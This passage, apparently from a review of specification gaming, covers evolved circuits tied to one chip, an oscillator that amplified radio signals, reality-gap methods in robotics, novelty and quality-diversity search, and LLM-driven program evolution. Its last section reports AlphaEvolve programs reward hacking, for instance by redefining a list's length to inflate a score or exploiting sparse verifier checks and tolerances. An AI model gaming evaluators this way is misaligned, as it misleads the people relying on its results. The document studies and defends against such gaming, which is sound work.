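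The 2019 study suggests that much of this difference may come from how the agents choose actions. Agents in evolutionary work usually take the action their network rates highest, while those in reinforcement learning often draw actions at random from a distribution. This could matter for exploits that need an exact sequence of moves, as the one with the blinking platforms may have. An agent that departs from its preferred action only 1 per cent of the time will complete a given sequence of 200 moves in about 13 per cent of attempts, so it could miss such a bug whether or not its training used gradients.

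## Circuits and robots evolved for the real world

Many of the exploits in earlier sections depended on simulator errors, such as energy that came from a numerical rule or from late contact forces. One possible remedy is to score every candidate in the physical world, as researchers at the University of Sussex did with electronic circuits in the 1990s. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1996) warned in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that simulation was problematic for such work and that evolved hardware would need to tolerate noise and faults. The real circuits could not exploit errors in simulated physics, but some worked only on one chip, in a narrow temperature range or near a particular piece of equipment.

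### A circuit that depended on its chip

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of many small cells whose functions and connections software can change. He evolved a circuit in a corner of the chip measuring 10 by 10 cells. Eighteen bits set each cell's function and its links to its four neighbours, so the genotype was a string of 1,800 bits.

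The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A designer would normally time the input with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor outside the chip, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell responds within 5 nanoseconds, and even the faster wave has a period of about 100,000 nanoseconds, so the circuit had to measure times some 20,000 times longer than any cell's delay, which many people thought impossible.

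A genetic algorithm with a population of 50 loaded each string onto the real chip. Each circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, while an analogue integrator added up its output voltage. The score was

(1/10) · | k₁ Σ iₜ (1 kHz bursts) − k₂ Σ iₜ (10 kHz bursts) |

where iₜ is the integrator's reading for burst t. The score rises with the difference between the two average outputs, and the absolute value lets either tone produce the high one.

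Thompson needed the constants k₁ and k₂ because the search exploited a measurement error. A circuit that simply connected its input to its output should have scored zero, since both square waves are high half the time. But the integrator's readings for the two waves differed by about 0.7 per cent. With both constants set to 1, this difference earned points, and the search got stuck on these useless circuits. Thompson chose constants that cancelled the error, which came from the measuring instrument and not from a simulator.

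The score also had to reflect small improvements. In earlier experiments, Thompson checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, and the search failed.

The best of the first 50 random circuits produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 220, the best circuit mostly copied its input. By generation 1,100, its output was almost steady for the 1 kHz tone, but later circuits lost this behavior and produced waveforms that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer. The last visible faults disappeared around generation 4,100, and he stopped at generation 5,000. The whole experiment took two to three weeks, including about two weeks for 250,000 tests of five seconds each.

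The strange waveforms arose because a logic gate is a group of transistors that amplifies strongly. Designers follow rules that keep its output at one of two voltages, except briefly when it switches. The search didn't have to follow these rules, so it could use the voltages in between, as well as loops of gates without a clock.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed as many as he could at constant outputs without changing the circuit's behaviour. This left 32 cells, including several with no wired path to the output. Fixing one of these in the top-left corner caused unwanted pulses or a short delay. Fixing another, in the bottom right, severely disrupted the circuit, although its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis indicated that they slightly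 changed the delays of signals passing beside or through them, but did not establish which physical effect the circuit used to measure the length of the input pulses.

The chip's temperature had stayed within 5°C of 31.2°C during the search, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then heated it to 43.0°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. In each case, the output for one of the two tones became unsteady. The circuit could measure time only through its own components, whose resistance and delays change with temperature.

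He also loaded the design into a different region of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and after 100 more generations the search had fully restored performance. Performance also fell when the original design ran on a second chip of the same type.

This dependence is a failure for some goals but not others. Thompson's circuit is a good solution if someone needs one working device at a stable temperature, but it is a poor design for mass production because the score didn't measure how well it worked on other chips.

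Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, also found this dependence when they used a modern chip. The manufacturer had discontinued Thompson's FPGA, and later models used secret configuration formats. This had largely stopped such work until other engineers decoded the format of a cheap alternative. Whitley and colleagues first loaded a simple handmade oscillator onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz across the chips, a difference of almost 6 per cent.

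They then evolved an oscillator to produce a set number of pulses per second. When they moved the best circuit to three other chips, two gave no measurable output and the third ran at roughly 30 kHz with a different waveform. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. The circuit worked again once the chip cooled.

Even on its own chip, this oscillator was irregular, and its measured frequency was sometimes wrong by as much as 100 Hz. The score counted how often the voltage rose past a threshold in one second, so unevenly spaced pulses scored the same as an equal number of evenly spaced ones. This may partly explain the irregularity, although Whitley and colleagues also consider other explanations.

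### An oscillator that received radio waves

The score for Paul Layzell's oscillators was more elaborate, and some of them exploited it. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the experiment. Layzell wanted a circuit that oscillated at exactly 25 kHz without capacitors, which are expensive to add to a chip. He built a board on which software could connect ten transistors in any arrangement by opening and closing analogue switches.

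Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. In preliminary experiments, Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, and this gave the search nothing to start from. He therefore added points for any output signal, even noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

The first part, a, is the average amplitude of the output. The ratio of the lowest to the highest frequency measured during the test, f_min/f_max, equals 1 if the frequency is constant. The last part is largest when the average frequency f equals the target. The constant k sets the weight of frequency relative to amplitude. At 60 Hz or below, the score was only a, so that the 50 Hz hum of the mains supply would not count as oscillation.

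Half of the 20 runs produced true oscillators, within 1 per cent of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored well, but Layzell found with an oscilloscope that they were not oscillating stably. Their outputs were only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. They appeared to be amplifying radio signals from nearby computers.

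The first part of the score explains how the search reached them. An amplifier earned points for making any stray signal larger, and one that picked up a suitable radio signal also earned the frequency points. The board's printed metal tracks served as the aerial. They led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so even a faint signal could affect the circuit. Many of the circuits that did not oscillate also produced a higher output voltage when someone brought a hand close.

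The ratio f_min/f_max should have excluded unsteady signals, but Layzell measured the frequency only 20 times, at intervals of 100 microseconds. The test therefore lasted 2 milliseconds, in which a 25 kHz wave completes 50 cycles. If a signal drifted steadily from 20 to 30 kHz over one second, its frequency would change by only 20 Hz during the test, and its ratio would be above 0.999, almost the same as a perfect oscillator's. The radio signals were steady enough during the test, and changes after it didn't affect the score.

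A longer test would have exposed the fluctuations but slowed the search. Each circuit already needed 5 milliseconds to settle, and a two-second measurement would have made each test nearly 300 times as long. Remeasuring only the highest scorers a few seconds later would have taken less time. Requiring 100 millivolts from the start would have ruled out the weak radio signals, but probably also the early circuits that the extra points were meant to help.

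Sampling can cause a different error. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes an experiment at Bell Labs in which FPGA circuits met the scoring criterion by oscillating at a multiple of the target frequency. For example, if the target is 10 Hz and the evaluator reads the voltage 100 times a second, a 110 Hz wave completes exactly one extra cycle between readings, so it gives the same numbers as a 10 Hz wave. Layzell avoided this by using a circuit that converted frequency into a voltage before the computer sampled it.

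His circuits used other equipment in the laboratory too. Some of the earlier ones worked only while an oscilloscope was measuring them, because current flowed to earth through it. Certain oscillators ran until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. After Layzell reloaded them, they worked with the iron on or off, but not if he set the switches in a different order. They apparently needed some initial condition, such as an electric charge, that only the original order produced.

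Bird and Layzell see an advantage in this, arguing that no practical simulation could have produced the radio because a programmer has to specify in advance everything a simulated circuit can sense. The same restriction is useful to an engineer who wants a dependable circuit, because a simulated oscillator can exploit errors in the program but can't use a computer on the next desk unless someone includes it in the simulation.

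### Testing circuits in many conditions

To make circuits more general, Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. Each candidate would be scored on its performance across all of them. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. He was not certain this would work, since ten chips cannot cover every combination of conditions, but he was optimistic because the population had adapted easily to a new region of the original chip.

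He later built such a system, the Evolvatron. Whitley and colleagues describe it as a controlled environment that exposed candidate circuits to a range of conditions during evolution. He and Layzell also returned to the two-tone task, this time with robustness as an explicit requirement. Silva and Floriano summarise that experiment in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*.

A search that scores each circuit by its average across ten chips may keep one that is perfect on nine and useless on the tenth, because its average is still 90 per cent. Scoring by the worst chip would give that circuit zero. But the worst score is more sensitive to noise, and if every early circuit fails completely on at least one chip, they all score zero and the search has no basis for choosing between them.

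Varying the conditions only protects against circuits that depend on something that varies. If all ten chips are in the same room, a circuit that relies on radio waves from a computer there could work on all of them.

Garvie, Thompson and others at Sussex applied a related idea to a chip with 256 configurable transistors. *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, 2020) describes evolving circuits that had to work in several areas of the chip, which addressed their dependence on one particular set of transistors. The team went back to simulation for the robot that these circuits controlled.

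### How much noise a robot simulator needs

Physical tests are much harder to run on robots than on circuits. A robot needs time to move, someone may have to put it back at the start, and a bad controller can damage it. A search of 250,000 tests that each lasted 30 seconds would take about 87 days without a pause. Most evolutionary roboticists therefore use a simulator and have to deal with the reality gap, which is the difference between simulated and physical performance.

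In 1995 Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey tested whether noise in the simulator could reduce this gap. They used a Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with infrared and light sensors, and based their simulator on careful measurements of the robot. A genetic algorithm evolved neural networks for avoiding obstacles and for moving towards a light. The researchers compared versions of the simulator with no noise, with the level of noise measured on the robot, and with twice that level. They ran the evolved networks on the real Khepera and compared its behaviour with the simulation.

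Simulated and real behaviour matched best when the simulator's noise was realistic. In a simulator without noise, a controller can rely on a sensor returning exactly the same value every time the robot is in the same place, which a real sensor never does.

If a simulator has too much noise, a controller may come to depend on it. Imagine a robot that drives straight into a corner, where its left and right sensors give equal readings apart from noise, and that turns only if the readings differ by at least 3 units. If noise gives the difference a standard deviation of 2 in the simulator, the robot turns on about 13 per cent of time steps and escapes after seven or eight steps on average. If the standard deviation is only 1 in reality, the robot turns on about 0.27 per cent of steps and takes about 370 steps to escape. A controller that never evolved a way to leave corners could therefore score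 well in the simulator and get stuck in reality.

Extra randomness helped with the learned model of Doom because it compensated for the model's errors. The Khepera's simulator was already fairly accurate, and doubling the noise made it less accurate.

Garvie and colleagues built their simulator in the style of this 1995 work. They measured how fast their robot's wheels turned for each motor command and how its infrared sensors responded to wood at many distances and angles, then added noise at the levels they had observed. During evolution, the circuits ran on a real transistor chip, which exchanged signals with a simulated robot and its simulated surroundings. Afterwards, they connected the chip to the real robot by Wi-Fi.

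The controllers guided the robot to a visual target in an arena with obstacles, even though its camera was deliberately poor. Garvie and colleagues report that the controllers transferred "seamlessly" to the real world. This is good evidence that a simulator based on careful measurements can be accurate enough for a slow robot on a flat floor, but it does not show that the same method would work for a machine that jumps or handles soft objects, where the forces are harder to measure.

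### Minimal simulations

Measuring everything takes a lot of work, and Jakobi later developed a way to avoid most of it. In a *minimal simulation*, the designer first decides which features of the robot and its environment the desired behaviour needs, which Jakobi called the base set. The simulator models these reasonably accurately but varies them slightly from one test to the next, so that a controller has to tolerate small errors. Every other feature of the simulator is there only to make the program run, and the designer varies these so widely that no controller can rely on them.

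In one of Jakobi's tasks, for example, a Khepera drove down a corridor, passed a light on its left or right, and had to turn towards the same side at a T-junction. The base set included how the wheels moved the robot and how the sensors responded to the corridor walls and the light. The precise sensor readings in the middle of the junction were difficult to model and unnecessary for the task, so the simulator could make them unreliable.

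The variation works by changing which strategies score highest on average. Suppose an exploit gains 10 points when the simulator has a certain amount of wheel slip and loses 5 otherwise. If the simulator always has that amount, the exploit gains 10 points in every test. If each test instead uses one of five equally likely amounts, only one of which suits the exploit, it gains 10 points in one test out of five on average and loses 5 in the other four, for an average loss of 2 points per test. A strategy that doesn't use the exploit and gains 3 points with any amount of slip now scores higher.

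The method saves effort because an inaccurate feature can stay inaccurate as long as it varies enough. But the designer has to know what the behaviour depends on before seeing it. If the base set leaves out something the robot needs, the search may find no solution. If it includes something the simulator gets badly wrong, small variations around the wrong value will not reveal the error. The method also excludes any strategy that relies on a real feature the designer considered unimportant, as Thompson's circuit and Layzell's radio did.

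### Predicting which controllers will transfer

Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux developed a different method, the *transferability approach*. They suspected that the controllers with the highest simulated scores often transferred badly because they exploited poorly modelled parts of the physics. If so, the search needs information about where the simulator is wrong, which a few tests on the real robot can provide.

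1. **Test a few controllers on the robot.** For each, the experimenters measure the difference between its simulated and its real behaviour, for example in the path the robot follows.
2. **Fit a predictor.** From these examples, a surrogate model learns to predict the size of the gap for other controllers from how they behave in simulation.
3. **Search with two objectives.** The evolutionary algorithm looks for controllers with a high simulated score and a small predicted gap.
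4. **Test again.** From time to time, the method chooses a controller unlike those already tested, runs it on the robot and updates the predictor.
5. **Choose a controller.** At the end, the experimenters pick one that performs well and has a small predicted gap.

The search keeps the two objectives separate. Suppose gait A travels 1.2 metres in simulation with a predicted gap of 0.9 metres, gait B travels 0.8 with a gap of 0.1, and gait C travels 0.7 with a gap of 0.3. B is better than C on both objectives, so the algorithm discards C. It keeps A and B, because A travels further and B has the smaller gap. The *Pareto front* is the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both objectives.

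A small gap between simulated and real behavior would be useless as the only objective, since a robot that stands still does exactly what the simulator predicts. Selecting only for the simulated score would again favor robots that exploit the simulator's flaws. Searching for both lets the experimenters see how much speed they would give up for a more reliable prediction.

Koos and colleagues tried the method on a wheeled robot that had to navigate and on a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints that had to walk. Almost all of the testing took place in simulation, and about ten experiments on each physical robot were enough to find effective controllers that transferred well.

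Ten examples are few for a predictor that has to evaluate thousands of controllers. Like any surrogate model, it can have false optima, which here are controllers whose predicted gap is small only because nothing similar has run on the robot. Occasionally testing unfamiliar controllers reduces that risk, but the chosen controller should still run on the robot before anyone relies on it. The approach also cannot correct the simulator. If every good gait depends on a force that the simulator leaves out, the predictor can only steer the search away from gaits that fail. A related method lets a damaged six-legged robot recover by using physical trials to choose among many gaits found in simulation.

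### Varied, multiple and fitted simulators

Roboticists now often vary a simulator's masses, friction, motor strength, delays and sensor noise between training runs, which they call *domain randomisation*. It resembles Jakobi's method, but people usually apply it to a detailed simulator and vary the physical properties they are unsure about. It is also common in reinforcement learning. OpenAI used it in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, and widened the ranges automatically as the simulated hand improved.

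Wider ranges are more likely to include the real robot, but they make the task harder. A controller that must work on both ice and rubber may walk slowly on each, even if the real floor is always rubber. Widening the ranges also can't add an effect that the simulator lacks. If the simulator treats every leg as perfectly rigid, no change in mass or friction will make a leg bend.

Scoring each controller in several physics engines protects against errors specific to one of them. A robot that gains energy from the way one engine corrects overlapping bodies may gain none in another, so it loses its advantage if only its worst score counts. But different engines often share the same simplifications. Taylor and Massey found that each engine they considered became unstable in some situations, and a search over several engines could still reach a movement that all of them simulate badly.

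Engineers can also use gradient-free search to improve the simulator. They record how the real robot responds to a series of commands, and an algorithm such as CMA-ES adjusts the simulator's parameters until it reproduces the recordings. The objective is now the agreement between simulation and reality, and it can be misleading too. For a wheel at constant speed, the motor's push equals the friction:

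K u = b v

where u is the command, v the speed, K the strength of the motor and b the friction coefficient. Recordings at constant speed reveal only the ratio K/b, so a simulator with twice the true strength and twice the true friction fits them perfectly. It would still get acceleration wrong, and a controller evolved in it might stop too late in front of a wall. Recordings of the robot starting and stopping would tell the two simulators apart, provided that the engineers know the robot's mass.

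## Mazes where the score misleads, and search for variety

A score can mislead a search even if no exploit exists. The goal may have the highest score, but selection discards the candidates that would lead to it because they score badly. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem *deceptive* if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable time because following the score leads the search away from it. They compare it to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when a person tries to pull their fingers out. To get free, the person must first push their fingers together, which seems to make things worse.

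### A robot that stops at a dead end

Lehman and Stanley tested this with a simulated robot that had to drive through a maze within a fixed time. Six sensors measured the distance to obstacles in different directions, and four more showed the direction of the goal. A neural network turned these readings into two forces, one to steer and one to drive. A genetic algorithm called NEAT evolved the networks, starting with very small ones and adding nodes and connections over the generations.

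The score was

f = b − d

where d is the distance between the robot and the goal at the end of the run, and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. No robot can beat one that reaches the goal, so the score has no exploit. But d ignores walls. Suppose one passage ends 10 units from the goal, behind a wall, and the open route first leads to a point 60 units away. A robot that drives into the dead end scores b − 10, and one that has learned the first half of the open route scores b − 60. Selection keeps the first robot and discards the second, which was closer to a solution.

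The medium map had dead ends near the goal, and a robot had to weave to get past them. On the hard map, a robot had to pass through areas with much lower scores. Lehman and Stanley compared selection by score with random selection and with *novelty search*, which ignores the score and rewards new behaviour. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

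| Selection by | Medium map | Hard map | Hard map without two outer walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | – |

On the medium map the score worked, but it needed 56,334 robots on average and novelty search needed 18,274. On the hard map it was no better than chance. (A later passage of the paper gives it four successes instead of three, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

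### How novelty search works

Stanley got the idea from Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing the parents of each generation. Lehman and colleagues report that he was breeding an alien face when he noticed that its eyes had moved down and looked like the wheels of a car. He soon bred a recognisable car from it. If he had scored every picture by its likeness to a car, he would probably have discarded the face.

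Novelty search needs a description of each candidate's behaviour and a way to measure the distance between two descriptions. In the maze, the behaviour was the robot's final position, and the distance was the squared distance between two positions. The novelty of a candidate x is its mean distance to the k most similar behaviours seen so far:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest behaviour and the sum runs from 1 to k. The algorithm looks for these neighbours in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates that were very novel when they appeared. The experimenter chooses k, and *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), which tests another method on mazes modelled on these, uses 15.

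With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of (1² + 2² + 2²)/3 = 3. One that stops in an empty corner, 10, 11 and 12 units from its neighbours, has a novelty of about 122. The first robot to enter a dead end earns a high reward, but the hundredth earns almost nothing, so the algorithm favours robots that stop somewhere else. Some of those will be on the open route. The algorithm uses the goal only to decide when to end the search.

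The description of behaviour has to distinguish candidates that lead to the goal from those that do not. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. All positions on a circle around the goal counted as the same, so a robot on the open route could look identical to one in a dead end. A coarse description did much less harm if it distinguished distant places. With a four-by-four grid of only 16 final positions, the search still reached the goal, although it needed about three times as many robots.

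Novelty can also be too easy to find. Without the two outer walls, robots could leave the maze and stop anywhere in the empty space around it. Novelty search rewarded them for each slightly different direction, even though they didn't have to learn anything about the maze. This probably explains why it did little better on that map than search guided by the score.

Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. Controllers evolved for novelty walked significantly further than those evolved for distance. A distance score favours the robot that falls furthest, as it had favoured Karl Sims's tall creatures. Novelty search rewards a fall only if it is new, so after the search has found a few kinds of fall, a robot has to stay upright for longer to do anything new.

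### The MAP-Elites loop

Novelty search does not care how well a candidate performs. Quality-diversity search restores the score but compares only candidates of the same kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the best-known version, MAP-Elites, which later systems that evolve programs with language models have adapted:

1. **Draw the map.** The user chooses a score, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid of cells.
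2. **Fill some cells.** The algorithm generates random candidates, evaluates them, and keeps the best one in each cell.
3. **Vary.** It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the candidate there, by mutation, recombination or both.
4. **Evaluate.** The simulation returns the new candidate's score and its features, which determine its cell.
5. **Compare.** The new candidate enters that cell if the cell is empty or if it beats the occupant. Otherwise the algorithm discards it.
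6. **Repeat.** Steps 3 to 5 continue until the computing budget runs out or the map is full enough.

Suppose the fastest tall, light robot so far moves at 0.4 metres per second, and a mutation of a short, heavy robot produces a tall, light one that moves at 0.5. The new robot replaces the old one in the tall, light cell, and its parent stays in the short, heavy cell. A design can therefore improve through quite different designs, including slow ones that an ordinary genetic algorithm would have discarded.

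Some cells stay empty. Either no candidate with those features can exist, or the search failed to find one, and the map alone does not show which.

### Gaits and grasps that designers thought impossible

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. Each controller had 36 parameters, and its score was the distance the simulated robot covered in five seconds. The features were the fractions of time each of the six feet spent on the ground. With five values per foot, the map had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. After 40 million evaluations, which took about two weeks on one multi-core computer, the map contained roughly 13,000 gaits.

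One cell called for a robot that walked without putting a foot down. According to Lehman and colleagues, the team thought this was impossible, but the search filled the cell with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the feet's contact with the ground before the flip did not count. Lehman and colleagues class this gait as a valid solution. It met the stated conditions, and a robot with six damaged feet might need to walk this way.

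Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it could neither open nor close, expecting the arm only to push the box around. MAP-Elites found movements that struck the box against the gripper at an angle that forced the fingers apart. The fingers then held the box firmly, so the arm could carry it.

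Evolution can produce this kind of result without searching for variety. Lehman and colleagues also describe a simulated robot arm that Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved to reach a target, without keeping an archive of behaviours. Evolution suddenly took five times as long because a change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached the target by repeatedly turning its elbow slowly away from it and whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round a little each time.

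PPGA, a quality-diversity method that uses policy gradients, found a gait like the elbow walk. In *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) used it to train simulated walkers, including a humanoid, with the fraction of time each foot touched the ground as the features of the map. PPGA starts from one policy and trains separate copies of it with PPO, one to raise the score and one for each foot to increase its contact with the ground. Subtracting the original parameters from each trained copy gives a direction of change, so the humanoid has three. An evolution strategy then samples weights for these directions, and a negative weight on a foot's direction makes that foot touch the ground less. PPGA tests the resulting policies, adds the successful ones to the map, and shifts the weights towards those that improved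 the map most.

Although the simulator, Brax, can supply derivatives, Batra and colleagues used it for its speed and estimated their gradients with PPO.

Walking tasks usually end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time and keeps penalties after a fall from obscuring the good steps before it. Batra told Dharna and colleagues that the team removed the limit to see what PPGA would find. The team had assumed that the robot could not keep both feet off the ground almost all the time. The humanoid immediately fell over and slid along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground.

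This humanoid and the elbow walker learned by different methods, but both methods used a map with a cell for walking without feet and stored any solution that fell in that cell. This shared setup may explain the resemblance better than anything the optimisers had in common.

### Whether variety reduces exploits or multiplies them

An archive limits how far one exploit can spread. In an ordinary genetic algorithm, the descendants of a creature that scores well by falling over can take over the whole population. In MAP-Elites, they can take only the cells that match their features, so walkers with other features survive. This protection fails if an exploit works with any features. Suppose a simulator error adds speed to every robot that vibrates a joint, and the vibration barely changes how often the feet touch the ground. The fastest robot in nearly every cell will then vibrate a joint.

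The map also helps people notice odd solutions. Cully's team watched the elbow walker because it occupied a cell they had expected to stay empty. If the search had returned only its best gait, they would have had no such prediction to check, and that gait would probably have been a fast one on normal feet.

However, a search that uses a map with 15,625 cells looks for the best solution in each cell, and many of those cells lie in parts of the simulator that a search for the single best score would soon leave. In Nick Cheney's experiments with soft robots, the simulator was least accurate for very small bodies. A map with body size as a feature would have reserved cells for those bodies, and the search would have looked for the fastest one in each.

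Noise makes this worse, because each cell keeps the highest score it has ever recorded, which tends to be too high for the same reason as a surrogate model's best prediction. Averaging ten runs per candidate cuts the overestimate by about two-thirds. Batra and colleagues did this, then ran every stored policy another 50 times. Before the extra runs, PPGA had the highest *QD-score*, the sum of the scores in all the filled cells, on all four tasks. Afterwards it led on only two, although it still had the best single policy on every task.

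Measures of variety can mislead too. Batra and colleagues point out that a map full of poor policies can have a higher QD-score than one with fewer, better policies. For example, 2,500 policies that each score 1 have a higher total than 1,000 that each score 2. When they replaced PPO with another reinforcement-learning algorithm, TD3, the search filled every cell of the humanoid's map but found no policy that performed well. They attribute the full map to policies so random that they landed in distant cells by chance.

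The evidence on both sides is mostly individual cases. The humanoid case, which Dharna and colleagues published in 2026, shows that a quality-diversity method can reach behaviour its designers had ruled out, but not how often the same task would produce exploits with and without an archive.

The clearest practical benefit comes from Cully's real robot, which used its map to find a new gait after damage. It predicted the speed of each gait as the simulated speed plus a correction learned from trials of similar gaits. If a promising gait failed, the predicted speeds of similar gaits fell too, and the robot tried a different kind. With damaged or missing legs, it typically found a working gait in about a minute, after eight trials. Bayesian optimisation of the controller's 36 parameters without the map found no working gait. The simulator's predictions were wrong here because the robot had changed,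 but the same procedure could reject a gait that exploited a flaw in the simulator, provided the map also held a sound one.

Those trials also needed a reliable evaluator. The robot estimated its movement with a camera, and when damage made it flip over, the software sometimes gave a distance of several metres. The fastest gaits covered about 1.6 metres in five seconds, so a false reading that large would have ranked a fall above all of them. Cully and colleagues therefore set every reading below zero or above two metres to zero.

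## Programs evolved by language models

Most of the searches described so far change their candidates blindly, as GenProg did with the programs it repaired. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites the better programs, and an evaluator still determines which ones survive. These systems have produced new mathematics, but their users have also reported exploits that blind mutation would have been very unlikely to find.

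### The loop

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, explain that an AlphaEvolve user starts by writing three things: a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe the cycle that follows:

1. **Select.** The system picks some of the higher-scoring programs from its population.
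2. **Rewrite.** A language model receives them, together with the user's description and any advice, and writes new versions.
3. **Evaluate.** The evaluator runs each new program and returns its score.
4. **Store.** The better new programs join the population, and the cycle starts again.

FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines and used millions of samples from small language models. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models.

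FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A point here is a list of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a cap set is a set of points with no three on a line. Three different points a, b and c lie on a line when

a + b + c ≡ 0 (mod 3)

in every position. Any two points therefore determine the third, and a computer can check a set by looking up one point for each pair. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496, and checking it takes 130,816 look-ups. The evolved function only ranks the points. Fixed code then adds them in that order and skips any point that would complete a line, so a bad ranking gives a small set but never an invalid one.

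Georgiev and colleagues suggest that searching among programs favours simple, structured objects. Many of the best mathematical constructions can be described in short programs, which may not be true of the many mediocre ones where an ordinary search gets stuck.

When the team using AlphaEvolve only wanted a good construction, they evolved programs that search for one. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and was scored on the best one it found. One slow call to a language model could thus start a fast search through millions of constructions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23 of the team's 67 problems, matched them on 36 and fell short on the rest.

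### Mutations that use the meaning of code

Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, and found that reward hacking was a frequent failure. One program returned a new type of list for which it had redefined length.

In Python, a program can define its own type of list and decide what the length function returns for it. If an evaluator uses that function to count the points in a construction, it gets whatever number the program supplies.

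Random changes would almost never produce such a program. The definition takes perhaps 60 characters, and a random string of 60 printable characters has about a 1 in 10¹¹⁸ chance of matching it. Half a definition doesn't raise the score, so selection cannot build it up gradually. A language model, however, has trained on many programs that define their own types, and can write the whole definition in one step. It doesn't need a goal of its own to do this, because it is already prompted to write code that scores higher.

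AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluator, but that protection did not help here, because one of the commands in the evaluator's unchanged code now did something different. An evaluator can avoid this by accepting only plain data, such as a text file of numbers, and counting the entries itself.

Some exploits in these systems may still arise by chance. An evolved program may run its own numerical search, which can be as blind as a genetic algorithm and may test millions of constructions against the evaluator. The search can then raise the score through a rounding error or a loose tolerance, even if nothing in the language model's code refers to that flaw.

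### Gaps in mathematical verifiers

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the set-up of a problem. One source of loopholes was a verifier that checked a condition only at separate points, although the condition had to hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative and the verifier tests it only at multiples of 0.01, the verifier would accept cos(200πx), which equals 1 at all those points and −1 halfway between them.

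A finer grid only moves the problem to faster oscillations. A proper guarantee needs a limit on how steep f can be. If its slope never exceeds L in size and the tests are h apart, every point lies within h/2 of a test, so f can fall at most Lh/2 below a tested value. A verifier that requires

f ≥ Lh/2

at every test therefore guarantees that f is nowhere negative. The cosine has slopes of up to 200π, or about 628. With h = 0.01 it would need tested values of at least 3.14, and it has only 1.

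Terence Tao, one of the four authors, wrote in the blog post *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating" such exploits, such as using degenerate solutions or taking advantage of overly forgiving scoring of approximate ones.

Small tolerances can matter a great deal when records are close. A common test problem asks for 26 circles inside a square of side 1, without overlaps, whose radii have the largest possible sum. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, list 2.6340 as the best human result, 2.6358 for AlphaEvolve and 2.63599 for their own system, Vesper. If a verifier let circles overlap each other or the edge by a small amount τ, a program could add τ/2 to every radius and gain 13τ. A tolerance of only 0.000015 would then be worth as much as the difference between the last two results.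 (Nothing suggests that either result depended on this.)

Removing tolerances altogether can leave a search with too little guidance. In one problem about touching cylinders, Georgiev and colleagues found that a continuous score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of those that touched. The participants in Bäuerle and colleagues' study also added partial credit when only complete solutions would otherwise have scored. One participant warned that a 99 per cent complete construction may look very different from a complete one.

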